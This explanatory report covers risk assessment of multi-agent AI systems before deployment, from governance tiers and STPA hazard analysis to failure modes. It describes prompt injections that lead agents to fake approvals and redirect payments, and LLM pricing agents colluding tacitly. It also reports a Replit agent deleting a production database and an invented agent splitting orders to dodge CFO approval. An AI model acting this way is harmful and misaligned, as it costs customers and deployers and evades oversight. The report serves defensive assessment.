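# Risk and impact assessment before deploying multi-agent AI systems, and its limits against actors who ignore the rules

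## What is a pre-deployment assessment, and what counts as a multi-agent AI system?

A pre-deployment assessment is a study of a system that an organisation carries out before putting it to real use, to judge what could go wrong, whom the system would affect and whether to go ahead. Governments have required such studies for dams and highways for more than fifty years, and much more recently for software that handles personal data or makes decisions about people. Another recent candidate for assessment is the multi-agent AI system, in which several AI programs act with some independence and affect one another. These interactions can cause harm even when no single program is faulty.

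### Agents and systems of agents

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal in a loop, repeatedly planning a step, acting through a tool and observing the result. An agent booking a flight may search for fares, find that the cheapest one leaves from the wrong airport, and search again before it pays. Most of the agents now entering business run on large language models, the kind behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, divides such an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model plans. The harness is software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, and it may also stop at set points until a person approves. The scaffold adds tools, memory and outside services. Two companies can therefore build very different agents on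 the same model, one that only reads documents and another that pays invoices. A fixed sequence of prompts with no loop is not an agent under this definition, even if it is sold as one.

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows, even if different organisations run them. They can do this through a formal message, a sentence in plain English or a file that one agent writes and another reads.

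The term "multi-agent system" covers more than one might expect. Two running copies of the same agent count as two agents, because each has its own context and acts independently. Two employees' assistants that never exchange messages still form a system if one edits a calendar that the other consults. A company that has built only one agent becomes part of a multi-agent system when a customer's agent messages it.

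### Three tiers of control

What a deployer (the organisation or person that puts a system to use) can do about a multi-agent system depends largely on who runs the other agents. Reid and colleagues sort systems into three tiers by the minimum common rules that bind any two interacting agents.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation runs the whole system. For example, an insurer might use a triage agent to read incoming claims and hand each one to an assessment agent. The insurer sets both agents' goals and permissions, controls the network they run on and can read all the logs. It can require the triage agent to pass on a form with fixed fields (policy number, incident date, amount) instead of free text that the assessment agent might misread. If a test finds a fault, the insurer can rewrite either agent or switch off both. Governance still counts as singular if an outside vendor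 supplies the model, because Reid and colleagues treat the vendor and the insurer as jointly deploying one agent.

*Federated governance* covers agents from several organisations that share a set of rules. Large retailers already use pricing agents on Amazon's marketplace, under terms Amazon sets, to change prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. Each seller governs its own agent but cannot inspect a counterparty agent (one that its agent deals with but someone else runs) or copy it into a test environment. Each firm's logs cover only its own systems. A firm also cannot reverse a binding commitment its agent has made without the other side's cooperation, a dispute procedure or a court, all of which work at human speed. The remaining controls belong to whoever writes the shared rules and runs the shared infrastructure. The same limits can apply inside one company if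 two divisions have different interests and separate authority over their agents.

*Open environments* have no common rules, and nobody vouches for any of the parties. For example, a shopper's personal agent might go onto the web, contact a shop's customer-service agent and pick up a price-comparison tool from a public directory. OpenClaw, an open-source agent-building framework released in January 2026, let people do roughly this. Its agents checked in to flights and dealt with companies' service systems without a register of acceptable counterparties. AI also writes a growing share of the tools in public directories. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute on servers that offer tools to agents, which found that the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

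A deployer in the open tier controls little beyond its own agent. It can cap the agent's speed and spending, and it can narrow the agent's powers until the agent can do little damage, though this also makes the agent less useful. A deployer that wants a general-purpose agent has to rely on voluntary standards and identity registries that Reid and colleagues describe as largely immature. They advise assuming that any counterparty may be hostile.

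The risks accumulate from tier to tier, so a marketplace has all the problems of the claims pipeline and some of its own. A system's tier depends little on its sophistication, and even a very simple bot can be in the open tier. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a tier through its own deployment decisions, but they also caution that a system designed for human customers, which looks like singular governance, stops being that when a customer or supplier starts using an agent to interact with it. The insurer's pipeline could change tier without any decision by the insurer if claimants begin to file through their own agents, so an accurate assessment could be out of date within months.

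### Five kinds of assessment

People use "assessment", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, sometimes for the same exercise. The three are easiest to tell apart by the question being asked and who answers it. In the table below, "provider" means the organisation that develops a model or system and makes it available.

| Kind | Question | Who usually answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | What could go wrong, how likely and how severe is it, and is the remaining risk acceptable? | The provider or deployer, which also decides whether to proceed |
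| Impact assessment | How would the planned system affect people, rights and society, including people who never use it? | The deployer, often a public body, sometimes after consulting those affected |
| Model evaluation | What can the model do, and how does it behave under test? | The provider's researchers, or outside testers with access |
| Conformity assessment | Does the system meet the requirements that a particular law or standard lists? | The provider itself, or an authorised outside body where the law demands one |
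| Audit | Did the organisation do what it promised or had a duty to do, and do the records bear that out? | Someone independent of the team that did the work |

The insurer could need all five. A model evaluation might establish how often the language model misreads an invoice. The insurer would then use a risk assessment to decide whether that error rate is acceptable for this use. Reid and colleagues point out that the same failure can justify very different safeguards in two deployments, because risk combines likelihood with severity. An impact assessment should pick up the claimant with poor English whose claims keep going to the back of the queue, which the first two exercises would not necessarily do. A conformity assessment could pass the pipeline despite that problem if the list of requirements left it out. An auditor usually comes later and asks for the documentation.

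Model evaluation covers only one component of a multi-agent system. The claims pipeline consists of two agents, two harnesses and the link between them, and a good score for the underlying model is little evidence of how well the link works. The other four assessments can cover the whole system if someone sets the scope wide enough at the start.

When deployment begins is also open to argument. A company may run a new system on its own staff's work for months, or try it on a small share of live customers, and say it has not deployed anything yet. But an agent can do damage without dealing with customers. Reid and colleagues mention a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live production database.

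### From dams to algorithms

The impact assessment came to AI from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before taking any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must cover the action's expected effects, its unavoidable harms and the alternatives to it.

An impact assessment does not have to change the decision. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, a 1989 case about a ski resort in Washington State, the Supreme Court held that the National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to make informed decisions, even if those decisions are unwise. Lawyers have also argued for decades over which indirect effects an assessment must cover. In 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the court held that an agency approving a railway in Utah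 did not have to study the oil drilling and refining that the line would serve.

Privacy regulators took up the model in the 1990s. Since May 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has required companies as well as public bodies to carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights. If the risk stays high after safeguards, they must consult the regulator before starting. Unlike the American environmental statements, these assessments can stay private.

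In the same year the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed *algorithmic impact assessments* for public agencies that buy or build automated decision systems. Canada's federal government adopted a version for its own departments in 2019. Officials fill in a questionnaire before a system goes live, and the score determines which of four impact levels applies. Higher levels have stricter requirements, such as outside review and a human making the final decision. Departments publish the results.

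All of these schemes developed around projects with an owner, someone who proposes a dam or a benefits algorithm, can describe it in advance and can answer for it. The claims pipeline fits that pattern well enough, but the marketplace fits it badly because no seller can describe the whole system. On the open internet, there may be no whole system that anyone could describe.

### How common multi-agent systems are

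To describe the market in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial services and companies that sell agents. They found agents in most industries but very little deliberate coordination between them. Businesses mostly used agents internally, for work that a person or a program could check, or gave customer-facing agents a narrow script. When a customer-facing system had several parts, one agent typically passed the query to another and stopped working on it, so often only one was active at a time. Coding was the main exception, because commercial coding agents now start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. The evidence for these findings is thin, since the report's acknowledgements thank ten people for consultation on industry practice.

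Surveys of large companies give higher numbers. In April and May, the accounting firm KPMG polled 204 leaders of US organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion for *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026). The share that orchestrated several agents across workflows had doubled in a quarter, from 9% to 18%, while the share that deployed any agents barely changed, from 55% to 53%. *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026) gives a third-quarter figure of 25% for multi-agent systems, up from 6% in 2025.

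That last jump may be smaller than it looks. KPMG (2026) seems to have counted companies that orchestrated agents (9%) separately from those still developing multi-agent systems (6%) in its first-quarter figures. The 25% could combine both groups. The trade outlet TechInformed reports the same kind of split in KPMG's global survey, with 17% developing or implementing multi-agent systems and 9% orchestrating them across workflows.

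Survey figures also depend on what respondents call an agent. In Sinequa's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*, a software vendor's survey, 51% of respondents reported live agents, but only 24% had deployed anything that could carry out tasks autonomously with tools or work with other agents. The rest were running assistants and guided workflows. In a survey by the services firm Genpact, according to EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026), 79% reported agents in production and 20% said they used them broadly and consistently across functions.

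At least until recently, even agents in real use tended to need frequent human intervention. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 deployment teams. According to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), they found that 68% of production agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to step in. Models have improved considerably since then, so that figure may be out of date.

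Large companies' use of AI agents is not typical of the whole economy. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations was flat at 22%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of American businesses using AI of any kind at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, so McKinsey's smaller respondents are evidently keener on AI than the average business.

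Together, the figures suggest that deliberate multi-agent systems were still rare across the economy in 2026 but no longer rare among the biggest American companies. Reid and colleagues were probably right about the organisations they spoke to, but their findings were becoming out of date by the time they were published in August.

Consumers who use agents are harder to count. Someone who installs OpenClaw at home doesn't need a risk committee's approval, and may or may not have thought about the dangers. Executives can report which systems their companies have built, but they are unlikely to know whose agents are writing to their help desks. Payment networks may eventually have better information. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both banks see that an agent, not the cardholder, made the purchase.

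This leaves two problems. One is what to assess when the system's behaviour depends on agents that the assessor may not control or even know about. The other is what to do about people who do not assess, whether they have never heard of the duty, find it easier to ignore or intend harm. Reid and colleagues leave the second problem out of scope, saying that they do not examine failures in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules. A careful deployer still has to consider it, because in an open environment its agents will meet agents deployed by people who assessed nothing.

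## Why can agents that are safe alone fail together?

An agent that passes every test on its own can still do harm when it meets other agents, because some harms depend on how the agents' behaviour fits together. For example, American drivers pull over to the right to let an ambulance through and Indian drivers pull over to the left, and either rule works if everybody follows it. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the American rule and another on the Indian rule, then gave both descriptions of the same road scenes. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for copies without the training.

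The researchers created the clash on purpose, so the 77.5% figure doesn't show how often real fleets would fail. But an examiner who tested each copy against its own country's rule would probably have passed both, and training either copy to follow its rule more strictly would not have helped.

### Two lists of failures

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. The ambulance case is *miscoordination*, in which agents with the same goal fail to act together. In a *conflict*, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and no worse for the rest. Overfishing is the textbook example, and language models also overuse shared resources. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and colleagues, models share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution over many rounds. Even the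 most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. *Collusion* is unwanted cooperation, as when rival sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense.

Seven risk factors can lead to these failures:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another needs, and may have a reason to hide it.
- Network effects: a small change in one agent, or in which agents communicate, alters the behaviour of the whole group.
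- Selection pressures: training, or competition for users, favours agents with undesirable habits such as deception.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents react to each other's reactions. In 2011 two simple pricing bots on Amazon ended up asking $24 million for a biology textbook this way.
- Commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises, or can make all too believable threats.
- Emergent agency: a group acquires capabilities or goals that none of its members has.
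- Multi-agent security: attackers gain new ways in, for instance because one compromised agent can pass the attack on.

The factors overlap, and Hammond and colleagues do not claim the list is complete. The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *New Report* (2025), its announcement of the work, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) preceded the three-tier scheme of Reid and colleagues. It covers only systems in which one organisation controls every agent, and it lists six failure modes. The matches in the right-hand column are approximate.

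| Failure mode | What happens | Nearest entry in Hammond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent's slip becomes the next agent's starting point | Network effects |
| Inter-agent communication failures | A message means one thing to the sender and another to the receiver | Miscoordination, information asymmetries |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on the same or similar models miss the same things | Network effects |
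| Conformity bias | Agents adopt a confident colleague's view instead of checking it | Network effects, loosely |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent acts on wrong assumptions about what others know or will do | Miscoordination |
| Mixed motive dynamics | Each agent meets its own target and the organisation loses | Conflict, collusion |

Commitment problems, selection pressures and emergent agency have no obvious counterpart among the six, partly because the 2025 Gradient report leaves out adversaries and agents with separate owners. The report covers ordinary misunderstandings better. In one of its invented examples, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning no longer about to fail. An agent that writes public notices takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to resume normal use, and the surge in demand knocks the substation out again.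 In another example, one agent is responsible for keeping products in stock and a second for saving cash. They conflict over purchase orders until the first starts splitting large orders into batches of $9,999, just under the threshold for the chief financial officer's approval.

### An error that travels down a chain

A small mistake can do a lot of damage in a chain of agents if each one treats the previous agent's output as fact. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary manufacturer. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". A procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units and pays extra for fast delivery. A planning agent receives the forecast and the confirmation that materials are on their way. Both come from the same misreading, though they look like two separate pieces of evidence. The planning agent reorganises the factory,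 and a logistics agent books trucks and warehouses in three states. The company has committed millions by the time a manager notices.

The last three agents did what their designers asked. A human buyer might have remembered last year's order and called to check. An agent could do something similar only if it can see last year's orders and has a rule about unusual jumps.

Hammond and colleagues measured how quickly information can decay along a chain. They had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone, and answered the questions after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If the loss was even, each rewrite removed about 6% of the remaining correct answers, so a tester who checked only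 one rewrite would have seen roughly 90% correct and might well have approved the system.

This experiment probably overstates the problem for current systems, because GPT-3.5 is weak by today's standards and a humorous version is likely to lose some detail. Newer pipelines can still fail in a similar way. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper, describes a forecasting case in which later agents committed to a confident probability without checking that the evidence from earlier agents had any substance. This is a single case study, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

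### Several checkers with one blind spot

The natural remedy for a chain of errors is to add checkers. How much they help depends on whether they miss different things.

Suppose that five agents check the same documents and each misses 10% of the errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a given error is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the agents are identical and all miss the same errors, the chance is 1 in 10, which is no better than a single checker. Testing the agents one at a time wouldn't reveal this difference, because each agent catches 90% of the errors in either case.

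Real teams fall somewhere in between. Two copies of a model do not always give the same answer, because language models generate text with some randomness. Two models from different companies may share much of their training data, and with it some misconceptions. Even a small overlap in blind spots makes it much more likely that every checker misses the same error. Suppose that 1% of all errors fall into a blind spot that all five checkers share, and that their other misses are independent. Each checker still misses 10% of errors overall, but all five now miss about 1 error in 100, which is a thousand times the rate for fully independent checkers. A sixth checker with the same blind spot would barely change that rate.

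Reid and colleagues imagine a bank with five fraud-detection agents, all fine-tuned from one base model. Fraudsters find wording that the base model misclassifies. All five agents approve the fraudulent transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

Agents can also lose their independence by talking to each other. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* describes another case, in which a round of peer critique made a correct minority view disappear. Reid and colleagues cite work by Estornell and Liu (2024) in which debates between similar models tended to settle on the majority's answer, even when the majority shared a misconception. An organisation that wants independent opinions from several agents should therefore collect each agent's answer before letting them confer.

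### Prices that rise without an agreement

Sellers can keep prices above the competitive level without communicating if each expects that a price cut would bring retaliation. Economists call this tacit collusion. Older pricing algorithms could learn it too, but *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts that they often needed long training and that competitors could exploit them. Language models don't need long training to collude this way.

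In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents run competing firms in a simulated market. Each run lasted 300 periods, and each agent set a price in every period. It could see both firms' recent prices, its own firm's sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The agents could communicate only through their prices. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor was a machine.

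The study's demand formula shows why restraint can pay. If a unit costs 1 to make, it gives these profits per period:

| Prices | Profit for each firm |
|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 22.3 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.92 | 33.7 |
| One cuts to 1.66, the other stays at 1.92 | 41.2 for the firm that cuts, 20.0 for the other |

A firm that undercuts its rival gains about 7 in that period. If the rival responds and both prices fall to the competitive level, the firm loses about 11 in every period after that. An agent that optimizes for the long run and expects a response will not undercut.

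Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. In the first, they told the agents not to undermine profitability. In the second, they encouraged riskier exploration and noted that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales volume. Neither prompt would look suspicious to a compliance officer, yet prices exceeded the competitive level with both. The first prompt led to higher prices than the second, in some runs above even the monopoly price, and to total profits close to the monopoly maximum.

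To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had in the original run, which is good evidence that concern about price wars affects behaviour. This concern is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. The researchers describe it as a contributing factor.

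The researchers had chosen GPT-4 because it did best in an earlier experiment as a monopolist, where a high price is the right answer. An assessor who tested the agent alone would therefore have recorded its high prices as competence, even though the same pricing harms customers when two such agents compete.

The main runs date from December 2023 and January 2024, but the August 2026 version of the paper reports that the findings also hold with GPT-5.2, with unequal demand, and when firms use different pricing agents. The market is still simple, with a fixed demand formula and, in the main experiment, only two sellers. There is some evidence from real markets about older algorithms. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all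 markets with any competition.

Outside a laboratory, an assessor would also have to work out the competitive price. The formula gives that price in the experiment, but nobody has such a formula for shoes or hotel rooms. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion in simulated markets, lists separating harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation as an open problem.

### A request to a more powerful agent

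Organisations often try to make agents safe by limiting what each one can do. This can fail if an agent with few permissions can persuade a more privileged one to act for it.

Suppose an insurer has a triage agent that can read incoming claims but not pay them, and a payment agent that can transfer money but takes instructions only from other agents inside the system. A claimant attaches a document with a hidden instruction for any AI reader to record that a manager has approved the claim. The triage agent copies the false approval into its summary. The payment agent checks that the summary came from a trusted agent, then pays the claim. The claimant has triggered a payment even though the triage agent never transferred money and the payment agent never took instructions directly from an outsider.

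In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a similar case and called it the "confused deputy". A compiler had permission to write to a protected part of a computer, and a user without that permission could get the compiler to overwrite a billing file there. Language models make the problem harder because they receive instructions and data in the same stream of text. The assessor has to trace what each agent could get the others to do, because a list of each agent's own permissions will not reveal this problem.

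Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft tested something close to this in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), using a simulated market where some agents bought meals or building work for customers and others sold for businesses. The sellers could not take a customer's money, so the customer's agent had to send the payment. The researchers put several kinds of manipulation in the businesses' descriptions, including fake awards, invented reviews and text posing as an emergency system instruction.

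The results varied widely by model. With GPT-4o and two small open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run), fake instructions often redirected all payments to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to every tactic. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them but was somewhat vulnerable to the strongest fake instructions. A deployer can therefore reduce this risk substantially by choosing a more resistant model, at least against attacks that the model's developer has anticipated.

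An attack can also spread from one agent to the next. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Gu and colleagues in which a single doctored image compromised a network of up to a million agents through their routine interactions. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of compromised agents started at one and doubled every round, it would pass a million after 20 rounds.

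### Are these just single-agent faults?

A sceptic could reply that most of these failures come from familiar flaws in individual models. Models misread charts, believe what they are told and agree too readily, and several of them together do more damage than one. On this view, developers should fix the individual model, which would largely solve the multi-agent problem.

Some evidence supports the sceptic. *MASLab* (2025), which compares multi-agent methods in one codebase, analyses failures in AgentVerse running on a fairly small Qwen model. Formatting errors accounted for 22% of the failures on one benchmark and 57% on another. The researchers picked this case because it was an outlier, but they saw similar errors in other systems. A stronger model would probably avoid most of these errors.

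*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of such failures, gives a more mixed picture. It analysed 1,642 transcripts from seven multi-agent frameworks, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. It attributed 44.2% of the failures to system design, 32.3% to misalignment between agents and 23.5% to poor checking of the result. These categories don't show how many failures came from combining agents, because "system design" includes agents that disobey their instructions or repeat a step, and a lone agent can do both. Redesigning the systems while keeping the same model improved results by up to 15.6%, which is better evidence that the arrangement of the agents caused some of the failures, though many remained after the redesign.

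More recent work has not produced a better estimate. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies what goes wrong when agents deliberate over several rounds, but it covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often deliberation fails.

One way to sort the cases is to ask whether the harm would remain if every agent did its own job perfectly. The misread chart, the formatting errors and most of the conformity would disappear, so the sceptic is right about those. The ambulance would still be stuck, because both drivers were following their rules. Prices would stay high, and the stock-keeping agent would still be working against the cash-saving agent. The "stable" substation probably belongs with the harms that would remain, since each agent used the word correctly for its own field.

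The shared blind spot is harder to classify. Perfect checkers would have no blind spots, so in one sense it is an ordinary fault in the individual checkers. But as long as checkers are imperfect, the overlap between their misses is a property of the group, and no test of a single checker can measure it. Borrowed permissions are similarly hard to classify. A model that never obeyed hidden instructions would close the insurer's loophole, but the triage agent could still trigger the same payment by mistake.

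*Magentic Marketplace* reports another borderline case, in which customers' agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, whichever model they ran on. A simple test can find this habit in an individual agent, and it may be harmless when the offers are equally good. In a market, however, it gives sellers a reason to answer quickly instead of improving what they sell. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the habit also partly explains why customers did worse with more choice. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. All the businesses and customers were synthetic, and neither side learned from experience, so it is still only a prediction that sellers would compete to answer first.

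*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) disagrees with the sceptic, claiming that single-agent evaluations cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or information leaks. That claim is too strong for cascading failures, because an assessor who knows how often the forecasting agent misreads charts and what the other agents do with a forecast can make a rough prediction. It is closer to the truth for collusion, where the assessor needs to measure the price two agents reach together.

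Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination will tend to decline as agents get better at communicating and predicting each other. But they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because the agents' own objectives are at odds with the outcome everyone else wants. The GPT-5.2 result is consistent with this warning, since a much more capable model still did not bring prices down to the competitive level.

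## How is a multi-agent system assessed before deployment?

An assessment of a multi-agent system has to cover the agents, the links between them, and the people and software that give them authority. The assessor sets a boundary, maps the system, lists hazards, estimates how likely and serious they are, runs tests and chooses controls. Someone then decides whether to deploy the system and what would require a new assessment. The steps overlap in practice because tests often reveal hazards that nobody had listed.

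Reid and colleagues give an example that is useful at every step. A company sends a purchasing agent to an online marketplace to buy server hardware from suppliers' agents. A manager lets it spend up to $20,000. Server maintenance prolongs the negotiation over several days. Partway through, the manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the access-management system, the software that records who may do what. But the agent read its limit only at the start and closes a deal above $10,000. The company's only practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

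This is only slightly ahead of current practice. Agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits, though the suppliers' side is still human. Suppose that the company in the example had assessed its agent before using it. (Its records, test results and decisions are imaginary.)

### Setting the boundary and mapping the links

A sensible assessment covers anything that can change what an agent is allowed to do or make its actions hard to undo. For the company, that means the purchasing agent, the manager, the access-management system, the payment process and the marketplace. The assessment also covers the suppliers' agents because their offers affect what the purchasing agent does, even though the company cannot inspect them. If the team assessed only the purchasing agent, it would measure how well the agent bargains and might never look at the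 access-management system.

The team also has to define the agent's job. Conventional risk management expects a full list of planned activities, which nobody can write for a general-purpose agent. Reid and colleagues say this keeps many agents from getting past the experimental stage. The usual solution is to narrow the job. A team can assess an agent that buys servers from approved sellers on one marketplace, but probably not one that "handles purchasing". Reid and colleagues also suggest approving each of an agent's plans instead of the agent itself, though they present this as an open question.

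Next, the team maps each link, recording what passes along it, how often, and whether the company can reverse the result:

- Manager to access-management system: the spending limit, which the manager can change at any time.
- Access-management system to purchasing agent: the same limit, which the agent reads once per negotiation.
- Purchasing agent to and from suppliers' agents: offers and counteroffers, over hours or days.
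- Purchasing agent to marketplace: acceptance of an offer, which the company cannot reverse alone.

The problem is already visible, since the agent reads its limit once but may negotiate for days. A plain list of permissions would have hidden it, because the list would have shown the agent's limit as $10,000 after the manager's correction.

### Listing the hazards

Many established methods of hazard analysis start from the parts of a system. Failure mode and effects analysis lists the ways each component can fail, and a fault tree traces an accident back to the failures behind it. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used neither in their study of a coding agent inside an AI company, because both methods deal poorly with harmful interactions between parts. In the purchasing example, the access-management system stored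 the correct limit, the agent obeyed the limit it had read, and the marketplace recorded a valid acceptance. A thorough analyst might still have listed an outdated limit as a failure of the agent, but this is easy to miss when examining one part at a time.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from control instead. Nancy Leveson developed the approach behind it, and she and John Thomas set out the method in the *STPA Handbook* in 2018. It treats an accident as the result of inadequate control over a system, whether or not anything broke. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the work into four steps:

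1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the system's boundary.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback returns.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would create a hazard in some situation.
4. Work out the scenarios in which those unsafe actions could happen.

*RL-STPA* (2026) lists a fifth step, which turns the results into safety requirements.

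For the company, one loss is having to pay for something that nobody authorised. The corresponding hazard, H-1, is a binding order above the current limit. The team then takes each command in the system and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the agent's command to accept an offer, the results might look like this:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The agent lets a good offer expire and the company runs short of servers |
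| Given when it should not be | The agent accepts an offer of $14,000 when the current limit is $10,000 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent accepts before the manager's approval arrives |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent keeps ordering after the company has enough servers |

It helps to word unsafe actions precisely. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas (2023) writes each one as a controller, a type, a command and a context, with a link to the hazard. His example is a computer that gives the command to shift into park while the vehicle is moving. The company's version would be "purchasing agent accepts an offer while the price exceeds the manager's current limit [H-1]".

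The fourth step is to find out how that could happen. The agent might have read the limit only once, or the update might be slow to arrive. A helper agent might still be using the old limit. The supplier's price might leave out tax and delivery. Each scenario leads to a requirement, such as "the agent must confirm the current limit immediately before accepting an offer".

The team should apply the same four checks to the manager's commands. The manager may cut the limit too late, seconds after the agent has accepted an offer. Improving the agent would not solve this, so the company needs a way to cancel an order.

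Carlucci and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. One of the methods revealed about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For instance, the documents named someone who could expand a deployment's scope but nobody who could reduce it. Real companies may have filled this gap internally. The purchasing company, similarly, can reliably give its agent authority but can't reliably take it back.

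STPA depends on judgement, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would plausibly find different hazards. STPA is also slow, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which describes cost as the method's main constraint, uses a language model to do some of the work. The paper then applies STPA to the resulting tool and finds new hazards, such as a report being emailed with unresolved validation errors.

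### Estimating likelihood and severity

STPA is a worst-case method, so it identifies what could happen without estimating how often. To estimate overspending, the company needs to know how many negotiations the agent will run, how often a limit falls partway through, and how often the agent then exceeds the new limit. The company's purchasing records answer the first two questions: about 1,000 negotiations a year, with a cut in 2% of them. For the third, the team simulates 200 negotiations in which the limit falls, and the agent overspends in 120 of them (60%). The expected number of unauthorised purchases is therefore:

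1,000 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 12 a year

If the average overspend is $4,000, this would cost $48,000 a year before any disputes.

The severity of a harm depends on more than the money lost. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues suggest considering how far a harm reaches, how fast it develops, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether it sets off other failures. An unauthorised order for servers affects few people, but it takes seconds to place, and the supplier may ship them before anyone notices.

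Rare failures are harder to estimate, because a short test may not produce any. If a failure has probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 300 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 1%. Reid and colleagues also recommend multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor, because a simulation never matches real use exactly. They advise a larger factor when the simulation is less trustworthy, but give no formula for choosing it.

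Some hazards have no track record from which to estimate a probability. Carlucci and colleagues decided against numerical risk modelling for loss of control over AI, partly because no catastrophic case has occurred. Ranking scenarios by severity is more honest in such cases than inventing a probability.

### Testing in stages

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing, in which the system gradually gains the ability to do real damage. The system starts in simplified simulations, then moves to a realistic but isolated sandbox, a small pilot with extra supervision, and finally full use with monitoring. If results at one stage contradict those from the stage before, the team should find out why before moving on.

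A simulation needs agents, an environment that responds to them, infrastructure that connects them, and controls that restrain them. The company's simulation has a hardware market with changing prices and stock, and stand-ins play the suppliers. The purchasing agent runs with the same model, prompt and tools that the company plans to deploy, because even a small change in wording can alter how a group of agents behaves.

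The simulation also needs a clock that can cover several days. Otherwise, most test negotiations would finish within minutes, before any manager had a reason to change the limit, and the agent would pass without facing a change. The team therefore has to lower the limit deliberately at different points in the negotiation.

In the sandbox, the company replaces its imitation of the access-management system with the real software but still spends no money. In the pilot, the agent makes small purchases and an employee approves each one. Reid and colleagues warn that this extra supervision can hide coordination problems. If the employee stops a $14,000 order, the pilot may look like a success even though the agent would have overspent. The company should therefore log what the agent was about to do before the employee stepped in.

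### Breaking the handoffs on purpose

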